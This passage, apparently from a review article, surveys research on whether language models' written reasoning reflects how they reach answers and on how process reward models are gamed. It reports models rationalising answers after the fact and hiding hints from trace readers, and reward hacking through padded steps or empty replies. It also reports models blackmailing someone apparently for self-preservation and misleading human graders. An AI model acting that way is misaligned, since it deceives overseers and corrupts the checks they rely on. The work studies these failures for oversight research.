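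The test only catches rationalisation that leads to a contradiction, so a model passes if it picks the right answer to both questions without reasoning and then makes up reasons. The test can also overcount, since the researchers estimate that about 2% of the question pairs are still ambiguous. That hardly affects the figure for GPT-4o-mini, but it could account for much of a rate near 1% or 2%.

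The same paper describes a kind of unfaithfulness that a careful step grader should catch. On problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, models sometimes reached the right answer by an invalid jump that they presented as proof. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one combination for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger *n*, though the trace contained no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model classified the step as an obviously invalid deduction.

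Arcuschin and colleagues looked only at correct solutions to 215 problems, so a check of the final answer would have passed all of these traces. In all three pairs of models they compared, the reasoning model took fewer such shortcuts than the ordinary one.

### Stopping the model partway

Another approach is to cut the trace short and ask for an answer at once. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this after every sentence of the trace. If the early answer already matches the final one, the rest of the trace probably did not produce it. How often the two matched varied widely between tasks.

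Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, combined this with two other methods. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. At many points along each trace they asked which option the model would finally choose, and got the answer in three ways:

- A probe predicted the choice from the model's activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to choose an option immediately.
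- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option that the model had indicated, or replied "N/A" if the text did not indicate one.

If the probe can predict the choice long before the monitor can, the model is writing as though undecided after it has settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. For example, R1 was given a multiple-choice question on the meaning of "New World Order". From the first step, the probe gave over 90% probability to the option R1 eventually chose, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

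The paper's performativity measure is the rate at which the monitor's accuracy rises over the course of a trace, minus the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time at every point, while the monitor improves steadily from 40% to 90%. The probe's accuracy has a slope of 0 and the monitor's has a slope of 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. If both improve at the same rate, it is 0.

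| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score of 0.417 compares slopes, so it does not mean that 42% of R1's reasoning was for show. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0, because the gap would be constant. Part of the measured difference may also arise because the monitor could answer "N/A" while the probe had to pick an option.

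Even so, the contrast between easy and hard questions is large for R1 and visible for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues say this is because MMLU relies mainly on recall, while GPQA Diamond needs several steps of reasoning.

Model size matters for a similar reason, since a small model may have to work out an answer that a large one can recall from memory. The researchers compared R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate it. On MMLU, the probe predicted the larger models' answers more accurately at the start of the trace. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The trend with size was not smooth, since results were similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

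The 41% figure also comes from this study. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer was at least 90% from start to finish.

Boppana and colleagues used these traces to test whether backtracking reflects a real change in the model's belief. They write in their abstract that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively when the probe shows large shifts in belief, but their counts show a weaker link. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks together made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. A trace with many second thoughts is therefore more likely to come from a question the model was unsure about, but a particular "wait" does not necessarily mark the point where its answer changed. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often just after a shift in the probe's prediction, but the pattern did not hold on GPQA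 Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the second thoughts tended to come before the shift.

### Settling halfway through

A model may also settle on its answer partway through the trace, long before the end. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of traces from three open-weight models. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at one point. For GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

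Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than question difficulty, which seems to conflict with the finding about R1. But they discarded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence. This removed the easy questions on which R1 was most performative.

They call everything after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To check this, they corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on hard mathematics problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed intact in 27% of runs for changes before the jump and 72% for changes after it.

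The last figure counts against the strong claim, because more than a quarter of the answers changed when only the later text was damaged. The comparison is also uneven. When the researchers damaged the early text, they removed the rest of the trace, so the model had no later text to help it repair its work, whereas it still had the intact early part when they damaged the later text.

Reasoning that checks an answer and finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. Adding up a bill a second time is useful even when the total comes out the same. Forced answers show that the answer stayed the same, but they cannot show whether the later reasoning would have changed it if it had been wrong.

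### Reading and changing an answer in advance

If the answer exists before the trace, it should be detectable in the model's activations, and changing it there should change what the model writes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested both predictions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five small models trained to follow instructions and four kinds of yes-or-no question.

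One probe predicted models' "yes" or "no" answers from their activations at the last token before the reasoning. It was built from the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored at least 0.98 on tasks that involved spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where most of the models gained more from writing out their reasoning.

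Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the "yes" or "no" direction to their activations as they wrote. Many answers flipped, and the traces often changed to support the new answer. In one example, a model that had reasoned correctly about Lionel Messi wrote after steering that he is a basketball player, and drew the conclusion that followed from that claim. In other cases the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them. A step grader that checks facts and logic could catch both kinds of error, so these traces are less deceptive than a valid derivation written to fit a copied answer.

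Steering in a random direction also flipped answers, though less often, because strong enough steering damages any model's reasoning. The researchers steered every token, including the ones that state the answer, so some of the flips may come from changing the stated answer directly.

A model can also have an answer before it reasons and still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models usually kept their answers. When they replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. Being able to predict an answer from activations is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning no longer affects it.

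The probe did worse on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model in the study, than on the other models in every task except anachronisms. Steering had almost no effect even on that task. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models work out more of their answers within the trace. Or this way of steering may not work on such models, and one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A probe shows that an answer is present but not how the model used it. Anthropic's circuit tracing can help show how. Cox and colleagues describe it as an analysis of circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations into more recognisable parts. Researchers can then follow how these features influence one another, which is how Anthropic saw Claude work backwards from the hinted answer in the cosine calculation. A cue test can reveal that the hint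 mattered, but only a tracing method can show that the intermediate step came from the answer. Anthropic demonstrated this on chosen examples, so the result doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Tests that change what they measure

Several of these tests alter the trace and observe the effect. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker et al., 2026) argues that the alteration itself can change how much the model relies on the trace.

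In one experiment, researchers had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in steps, then changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next result changed to match. On average, it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it ignored the altered number about half the time. The usual interpretation would be that the model had worked out the answer outside the written steps and did not need them.

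But when Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after the alteration, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of a sample of 60 traces. In another 10%, it compensated for the error without acknowledging it. For example, when the altered text read "252 + 500" but the problem was 252 + 175, the model subtracted 325 and reached the right total.

Their most informative experiment tested attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They recorded attention patterns from unaltered additions and made the model use them on an altered one. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), compared with 21.1% when it computed its own attention patterns as usual and 14.7% when it used patterns from other altered problems.

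This suggests that the model normally relies on the step but uses other information when the step seems wrong. A test that plants an error would then make the step appear unimportant. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5 kept adding correctly after Bao and colleagues scrambled the numbers in its steps.

All of this evidence comes from one simple task. Kang and colleagues also ran the first two experiments on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, but the attention figures are for a single step of the addition in GPT-OSS 20B. A few other steps showed similar but mostly weaker patterns. Forcing old attention patterns onto a new problem is also a drastic intervention. Still, the objection is a good reason to distrust results from planted errors that suggest a model depends little on its text.

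This objection is weaker against tests that leave the trace unaltered, such as cues, reversed questions and probes. Forced answering falls in between. Scalena and colleagues cut traces short to avoid the noise that comes from altering them. But a model forced to answer early may do work at that point that it would otherwise have done later in the trace, so a correct forced answer shows that the model could give the answer then, not necessarily that it had already settled on it.

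### Why the rates differ so widely

Researchers have run most of these tests on DeepSeek-R1. It contradicted itself on 0.37% of reversed pairs. Its reasoning omitted 61% of the hints that influenced its answers in one study and 25% in another. On 41% of MMLU questions, it seemed to have settled on its answer before writing its reasoning.

The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. Cue tests count only the answers that the cue changed. In Young's study, about 30% of the switched answers came without an acknowledgement of the hint, but these were only 10% of all the runs with a written hint. The reversed-question rate is a share of all pairs, including the many where the model knows the facts and a slight leaning towards yes or no makes no difference.

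The tests also flag different questions. A hint is most likely to sway a model that is unsure, while a forced early answer matches the final one most often when the model is sure. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful traces were more common where the model's initial belief was weak, and that answers that stayed the same with or without a trace occurred mostly where it was strong. A model could therefore do badly on one test and well on the other without the two results contradicting each other.

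How often researchers find a mention of the hint also depends on which text they read. Young searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final response separately. On average, 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the responses that a user would see. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The risk for someone grading steps depends on whether the model can already answer the question. On easy questions that it can, performative reasoning mostly wastes computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. When the model is unsure and a hint sways its answer, the trace may be a justification for a mistake. Every hint in Young's study pointed to a wrong answer.

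## Can a reader tell which steps produced the answer?

Cue tests and probes mostly assess a whole trace, but a step grader scores single lines. Some of those lines may have determined the answer while others had no effect on it. If readers could tell which lines affected the answer, step review would show something about how the model reached it, as well as whether its argument holds. Both people and judge models have done poorly at this, though how poorly depends on how a line's effect is defined.

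### People's guesses

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school word problems, all of which the models solved correctly. They counted a later sentence as dependent on an earlier one if deleting only the earlier one made the model write something with a different meaning at the later point. The models always picked their most likely next token, so random sampling could not cause a difference. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

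They then gave 80 people with university degrees the same 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. The target depended on exactly one of the four. As a hint, people saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a technical background nor extra time on a question made a measurable difference. Pooling people's judgement helped a little. On 25 of the questions at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and this majority choice was right 40% of the time, or on about ten questions where guessing would get six. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but its results section gives 40%.)

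People also scored much higher on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, so something in those traces seems to have led people to choose the wrong sentences. Each score is based on only about 25 questions, though, so a few unusual ones could have changed either result.

### A filler sentence that mattered

One of the problems says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asks how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the four options:

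- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is sentence C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number. Without C, the model would have started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

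The model can probably do without B because the 60 metres is also in the question, which stays in the prompt. C contains nothing about sprints, but it makes a list of small facts a natural way to continue.

In another case, R1 correctly worked out that 16 glasses would cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on R1's first line, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted that line, R1 went straight on to state the total. Most people had instead traced the question to an earlier line calculating the discounted price.

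### Is deletion a fair test?

The influence in these examples is real, since only the deleted sentence changed, and a reader could hardly have guessed it. But the test measures the effect on the next sentence, while a reviewer usually cares about the answer. In a question about a dance class, the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, R1 instead started working out 25% of 16 as a decimal multiplication. The test counted this as a different sentence, although the calculation is the same. Always taking the most likely token can also exaggerate small influences, because when two continuations are almost equally likely, a very small change in their probabilities can switch which one is chosen.

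Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes can miss steps that the model uses. If two sentences both give the length of a sprint, the model may use either one, so deleting only one doesn't change the answer.

A trace with a step deleted may also be unlike anything the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into a model's reasoning and found that those they had written themselves or taken from other traces had small, unstable effects. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced itself on a rerun had larger and more consistent effects. They also found that a deleted idea often comes back a few lines later, so they kept rerunning the model until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace, and only then compared outcomes.

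A sentence with no mathematical content can still affect the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, reran a model from each sentence of 20 traces on hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or backtracked changed the final answers more than calculations did. When the researchers instead forced an answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. These results are compatible because a plan determines which calculation the model will do, and the calculation supplies the number. "Let me break this down step by step" is a vague plan, so the model may well use it, though not as a premise.

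*State over Tokens* (2025), a later paper by Levy, Goldberg and colleagues, goes further and argues that a trace's tokens store the state of a computation between one token and the next, and that their role need not match what the words mean in English.

The deletion study is therefore good evidence that people cannot predict how a model will react to a missing sentence, but weaker evidence that they cannot tell which steps produced the answer.

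Macar and colleagues studied a higher-stakes case, in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The traces contain lines like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a safety reviewer would naturally read as the motive. Keeping all such statements out of the trace barely changed what the four models did, and had less effect than keeping out sentences that planned the blackmail. Self-preservation could still be the motive, since a model could act on a goal without writing it down.

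### Which steps change the odds of the answer?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, defined a step's importance by its effect on the final answer, using a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers call advantage:

$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,t-1)$$

Here "same answer" means the original trace's final answer. The estimate of each probability is the fraction of 50 model continuations from that point that reached this answer. This method avoids unnatural traces because no one has to edit the text.

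In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote a similar line, saying that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability jumped from about 52% to 94%.

Important steps were rare. When Qwen3-1.7B ran with its long-reasoning mode off, only about 2% of its steps on competition and school math problems caused a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points.

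Du and colleagues then asked judge models to find the important steps. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer, the whole response and one step from it, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers scored each judge on how well it ranked important steps above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the importance labels are estimates, and the researchers put the realistic maximum at around 0.6. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about 0.065.

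They also trained critics on this task, using the same kind of signal as automatically labelled process reward models. Training helped far more on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| Trained critics, on problems like those in training | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Truly important steps among the 0.5% ranked highest | 8–16% | 55–60% |

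Du and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the important step in a wrong response is often the one where the model states its final answer without having built up to it, and a critic can learn to flag such steps without understanding anything else. The other is that mistakes may be easier to see than the ideas that make a solution work.

Another of their results favours the first explanation. When they measured importance by the chance of reaching the correct answer, rather than the answer the model gave, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones, relative to guessing. Stating an unsupported wrong answer makes that answer far more likely, but it hardly changes the chance of a correct answer, which was already low. The shortcut would therefore stop working under the new measure, while an obvious mistake should still be easy to spot.

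The low scores on correct responses are less surprising given that a step has a high advantage if it takes the model somewhere it probably would not have gone otherwise. The reader can't see what else the model might have written. A critic with 27 billion parameters did about as well as one with 1.7 billion, which also suggests that the text lacks the information. But larger critics did improve when importance meant the chance of a correct answer, so better judges might recover some of that information.

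Steps outside the 2% may still have been needed, because the measure used by Du and colleagues finds the places where the outcome was in doubt. If a model always solves the problem about the discounted coat, the step that multiplies 80% by 90% has an advantage of zero, because the model was already certain to reach £125. The calculation still needs that step. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions, where a step can be necessary and have no advantage.

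A trace can include a debate that had no effect on the verdict. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 real anecdotes and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. At least one step made a difference in 58% of the traces. When they added a line saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%. The traces were only slightly shorter, and in the example the paper prints in full, the model still gives arguments for both sides before agreeing with the expert.

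### Decorative second thoughts

Readers tend to find a trace more convincing when the model stops to check its work. These checks, which researchers sometimes call "aha moments", matter little if the model ignores the result. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a step decorative if it has almost no causal effect on the answer.

Their test adds a small random amount to the numbers in a step, forces the model to answer at once, and measures how far its confidence in the original answer moves. They do this first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

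$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

For example, if changing the step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second, the score is 0.06. The researchers treat steps scoring 0.005 or less as decorative.

The second part of the test matters most for self-checks. A check that confirms a correct answer looks useless when the earlier steps are intact. But if the model really uses the check, it should bring the model back towards the right answer when those steps are altered.

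On the MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps were decorative, as were nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The decorative steps were scattered among steps that did affect the answer. In one trace, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait" and recomputed the value to more decimal places. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005.

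Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases where the earlier steps contained errors and the check was correct, but the model followed the errors anyway. When they shifted the model's activations towards those typical of high-scoring steps, it answered correctly in up to about 51% of these cases. So the model could often have used a check that it had ignored.

The score is useful: removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The exact shares of decorative steps are less certain, because models sometimes notice a planted error and work around it, as Kang and colleagues found with additions. A step the model relies on would then look decorative.

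*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished trace mostly follows whatever answer the text states explicitly. If so, altering a line that states the answer would have a large effect even if the answer was worked out elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, as this would predict, but their result is hard to reconcile with Scalena and colleagues' finding that the later part of a trace often has little effect.

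### Judges are better at logic, up to a point

A reader can check from the text whether a step follows from the lines before it. Mittal and Arike tested three models on this, using 450 solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. They replaced one middle step in each solution with a plausible version that broke the logic. In one task, they gave each model the steps up to that point and asked whether the last one followed. In the other, they gave it the whole solution and asked it to locate the error.

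| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: caught the bad step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: rejected the original, sound step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: found the exact step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: reported an error in a sound one | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The judges were fairly good at checking one step but raised many false alarms when they had to search a whole solution. o4-mini's misses were more common on steps with little mathematical notation, which suggests that models may struggle to grade arguments in ordinary prose. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

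Even a perfect judge of logic and completeness would approve the coat derivation that a model wrote to fit an answer key, because the judge evaluates the written steps, not the model's computation.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) contains over 1,000 traces, each labeled for whether it reflects the model's internal decision process. But Mittal and Arike note that people supplied the labels. To the extent that these people judged from the text, they had the same difficulty as any other reader in telling which steps produced the answer.

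Readers' impressions of faithfulness are poor evidence of which steps produced the answer. In the user studies reported in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated R1's traces lowest for faithfulness and correct traces generated by an algorithm highest. Participants could not see any model's computation, so they were probably rating clarity instead.

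### What a reviewer can certify

A careful reviewer can certify that a trace contains a valid argument for its answer. For a proof, that may be all anyone needs.

The text can also show that a trace is not a full account of how the model got its answer. If the steps lead to 12 and the model answers 15, something else produced the 15. If a model cites a "careful examination" that appears nowhere in its trace, the examination either happened outside the trace or did not happen. A trace without such gaps may still be unfaithful, so a reader cannot confirm faithfulness from the text alone.

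A reviewer also cannot confirm by reading the trace that a particular step changed the answer, or that a self-check would have caught a mistake. Both depend on what the model would have done if the text had been different. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its work, there is good reason to think the text carries some of the computation, but a reviewer would have to test the model to find out whether it can.

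An influence on the answer can be spread across many steps of a trace. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a model had followed a professor's hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, added the opening of the trace, and let the model continue. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have worked through many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint, a difference that a reviewer grading one trace line by line could not notice.

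## What do models learn to write when step scores are the reward?

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write high-scoring text, whatever earned the score. If a step grader approved only correct and useful steps, a model could raise its score only by writing more of them. Real graders also approve some wrong steps and some idle ones, which are correct but add nothing to the argument.

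*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a PRM scored a step at 0.973 even though it required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. A perfect checker of correctness would reject that step. But if Trace A followed "17 × 20 = 340" with an idle step that repeats the result, such as "So the first part comes to 340", the checker would find nothing wrong with it.

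### Editing finished traces

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how well two open PRMs detect bad reasoning. They had GPT-4o edit maths solutions in eight ways and compared the PRMs' scores before and after. The Skywork PRM estimates at each step whether the solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

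Some edits changed only the wording, and a good grader should ignore those. With others, the solution should have lost most of its score. In one of these, a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work appeared under a question about the length of a red rope.

| Average change in score | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution placed under a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
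| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Tiwari and colleagues report that Skywork and Qwen had opposite weaknesses on the more serious edits. When the question was swapped, Skywork typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly kept its score high. Qwen often detected invented assumptions, though it missed many, and Skywork usually lowered its score by less than Qwen did.

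The averages fit this account for invented assumptions but not for swapped questions, where Skywork's average drop of 0.20 is hard to reconcile with a typical drop of 0.8. The safer conclusion is that both PRMs detected these faults inconsistently. Both also gave fairly similar scores when there was no question, which suggests that their scores depend partly on whether a text looks like a good solution to some question.

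Some of the missed assumptions may have been harmless. The paper's example adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a remainder problem. Nothing justifies the assumption, but the rest of the calculation can still be right if no later step uses it.

### Training on step scores alone

Reinforcement learning favours any change that raises the score, whereas nobody chose these edits for that purpose. To test which changes it would favour, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The only reward was the PRM's score, with no bonus for a right answer.

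With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. (The paper's abstract puts the scores above 0.9, which fits the Qwen run better than the Skywork one.)

The model trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. The other model always replied, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

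That reply makes sense because the researchers scored each solution by the lowest score the Qwen PRM gave any of its steps. Every attempted calculation could lower the solution's score, and a small model makes many mistakes on AIME problems. Writing sentences without mathematics avoids the risk of a mathematical error.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced PURE, describes models that produced responses with one step or none, and models that wrote preliminary thinking but never solved the problem. It attributes this last behavior to adding up step rewards. In one of its examples, a response has three steps of thinking followed by six steps of solution, some of them wrong. The PRM gives the thinking high scores and the wrong steps low scores. Adding up the rewards then makes the thinking more likely and the wrong steps less likely, and after enough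 updates the model writes only the thinking.

PURE's minimum rule removes this shortcut because it makes every step of such a response less likely, the first wrong step most of all. But the rule does not stop a model from writing almost nothing, as the Qwen run shows. To deal with one-step responses, Cheng and colleagues also had to change the baseline against which training compares rewards.

### How much of the gain was style?

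Tiwari and colleagues estimated that style accounted for 43% of the gain in Skywork's scores. They tested the trained model on problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the PRM rewarded only the mathematics, the scores should have stayed the same.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
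| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training had added 0.395 to the score, and rewording took away 0.169 of it:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 0.43$$

This seems to contradict the editing test, where rewording hardly mattered. A likely explanation is that ordinary solutions contain few of the phrases that the PRM favours. Training had selected for those phrases, so rewording removed wording that had been raising the score.

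The estimate is still rough because the editing test used a larger Skywork PRM than the training run did, and the comparison does not include reworded solutions from the untrained model. If the smaller PRM gives lower scores to reworded text in general, 43% is too high.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component because it survived rewording, but it doesn't measure better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. The model may have learned to write more steps or equations, which would survive rewording whether or not they were correct.

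### Would this happen in ordinary training?

The experiment's setup made reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, unusually likely. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely solves an AIME problem, so the PRM was mostly ranking wrong solutions against each other. A stronger model could have got high scores by solving the problems. The researchers also trained against only two PRMs and left out the answer check that would have given an empty reply no reward.

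Other experiments suggest that the choice of reward matters. Cheng and colleagues found less reward hacking when they added answer checks for a tenth of the training data, which also produced their best model. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that under two existing kinds of step reward, the reward rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. A method that tied the step rewards to the final outcome avoided this. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model had higher average accuracy with PRM rewards than with answer checks alone.

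So a PRM's score can rise a lot even when the mathematics doesn't improve, but the near-zero accuracy should not be taken as typical of step grading.

### Human graders

When a model is trained on rewards designed to imitate human approval, people can also come to approve more of its wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using whole answers, not steps. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a program. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely did. In one of the two story experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model was never given the story. The model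 in training was given only the opening, which was too little to settle the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Chandna and colleagues reran that experiment with a newer model, giving both it and the reward model enough of the story, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study. The original result therefore still shows people accepting more wrong answers, but from a model that seldom had enough information to answer correctly.

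### Padding and reordering

The experiments so far mostly concern wrong steps, but a model can also raise its score by adding correct steps that don't contribute to the solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), an early report of the problem, found that training on PRM scores led to unnecessary steps or nonsensical text. It proposed ways of limiting the reward so that extra steps would not increase it.

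How much padding pays depends on how the step scores become one score. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work this out for a simple average. If a trace has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone inserts $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the trace's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r)$$

Suppose a faulty four-step solution has an average step score of 0.60. Adding four safe restatements that score 0.90 each raises the average to 0.75 without fixing the fault. Padding raises the average whenever the added steps score above it, so weak solutions can gain the most.

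Real training rewards can contain such an average. Rahman and colleagues tried one that combined a verdict on the whole solution with the share of steps the PRM judged correct, weighted at 40%. A solution with three correct steps out of four gets 0.30 from that share. If the model splits the three correct steps into nine smaller ones, nine out of ten steps are correct, and the same mathematics gets 0.36.

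Shihab and colleagues tested five PRMs on 4,687 traces, about half of which contained a planted error. They inserted restatements, reordered independent steps, or added words such as "clearly" and "by definition". These changes were meant to leave the solution's correctness unaffected. The table shows how often each change raised a trace's score by more than 10%.

| PRM | Restatements added | Steps moved | Confident words added |
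|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

RLHFlow's scores were only weakly correlated with correctness before the steps were reordered (0.10, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the others), so its apparent lead in robustness may not mean much. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell from 0.38 to about 0.23 after reordering. Some of that drop may be justified, because people who checked 500 traces found that about 11% of the reorderings had damaged the reasoning. The other traces weren't checked, so more damaged ones probably remained in the test.

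The Qwen figure is high partly because the step scores were averaged. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score from the same PRM as the total, so an extra step could raise the total only if it led the PRM to give higher scores to the weak steps after it.

Padding also does not reliably raise scores across PRMs. It slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score, although more than a fifth of the individual traces scored higher. Shihab and colleagues did not train a model on any of these scores, so their results show which weaknesses a model could learn to exploit, but not which ones it would.

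### True sentences that add nothing

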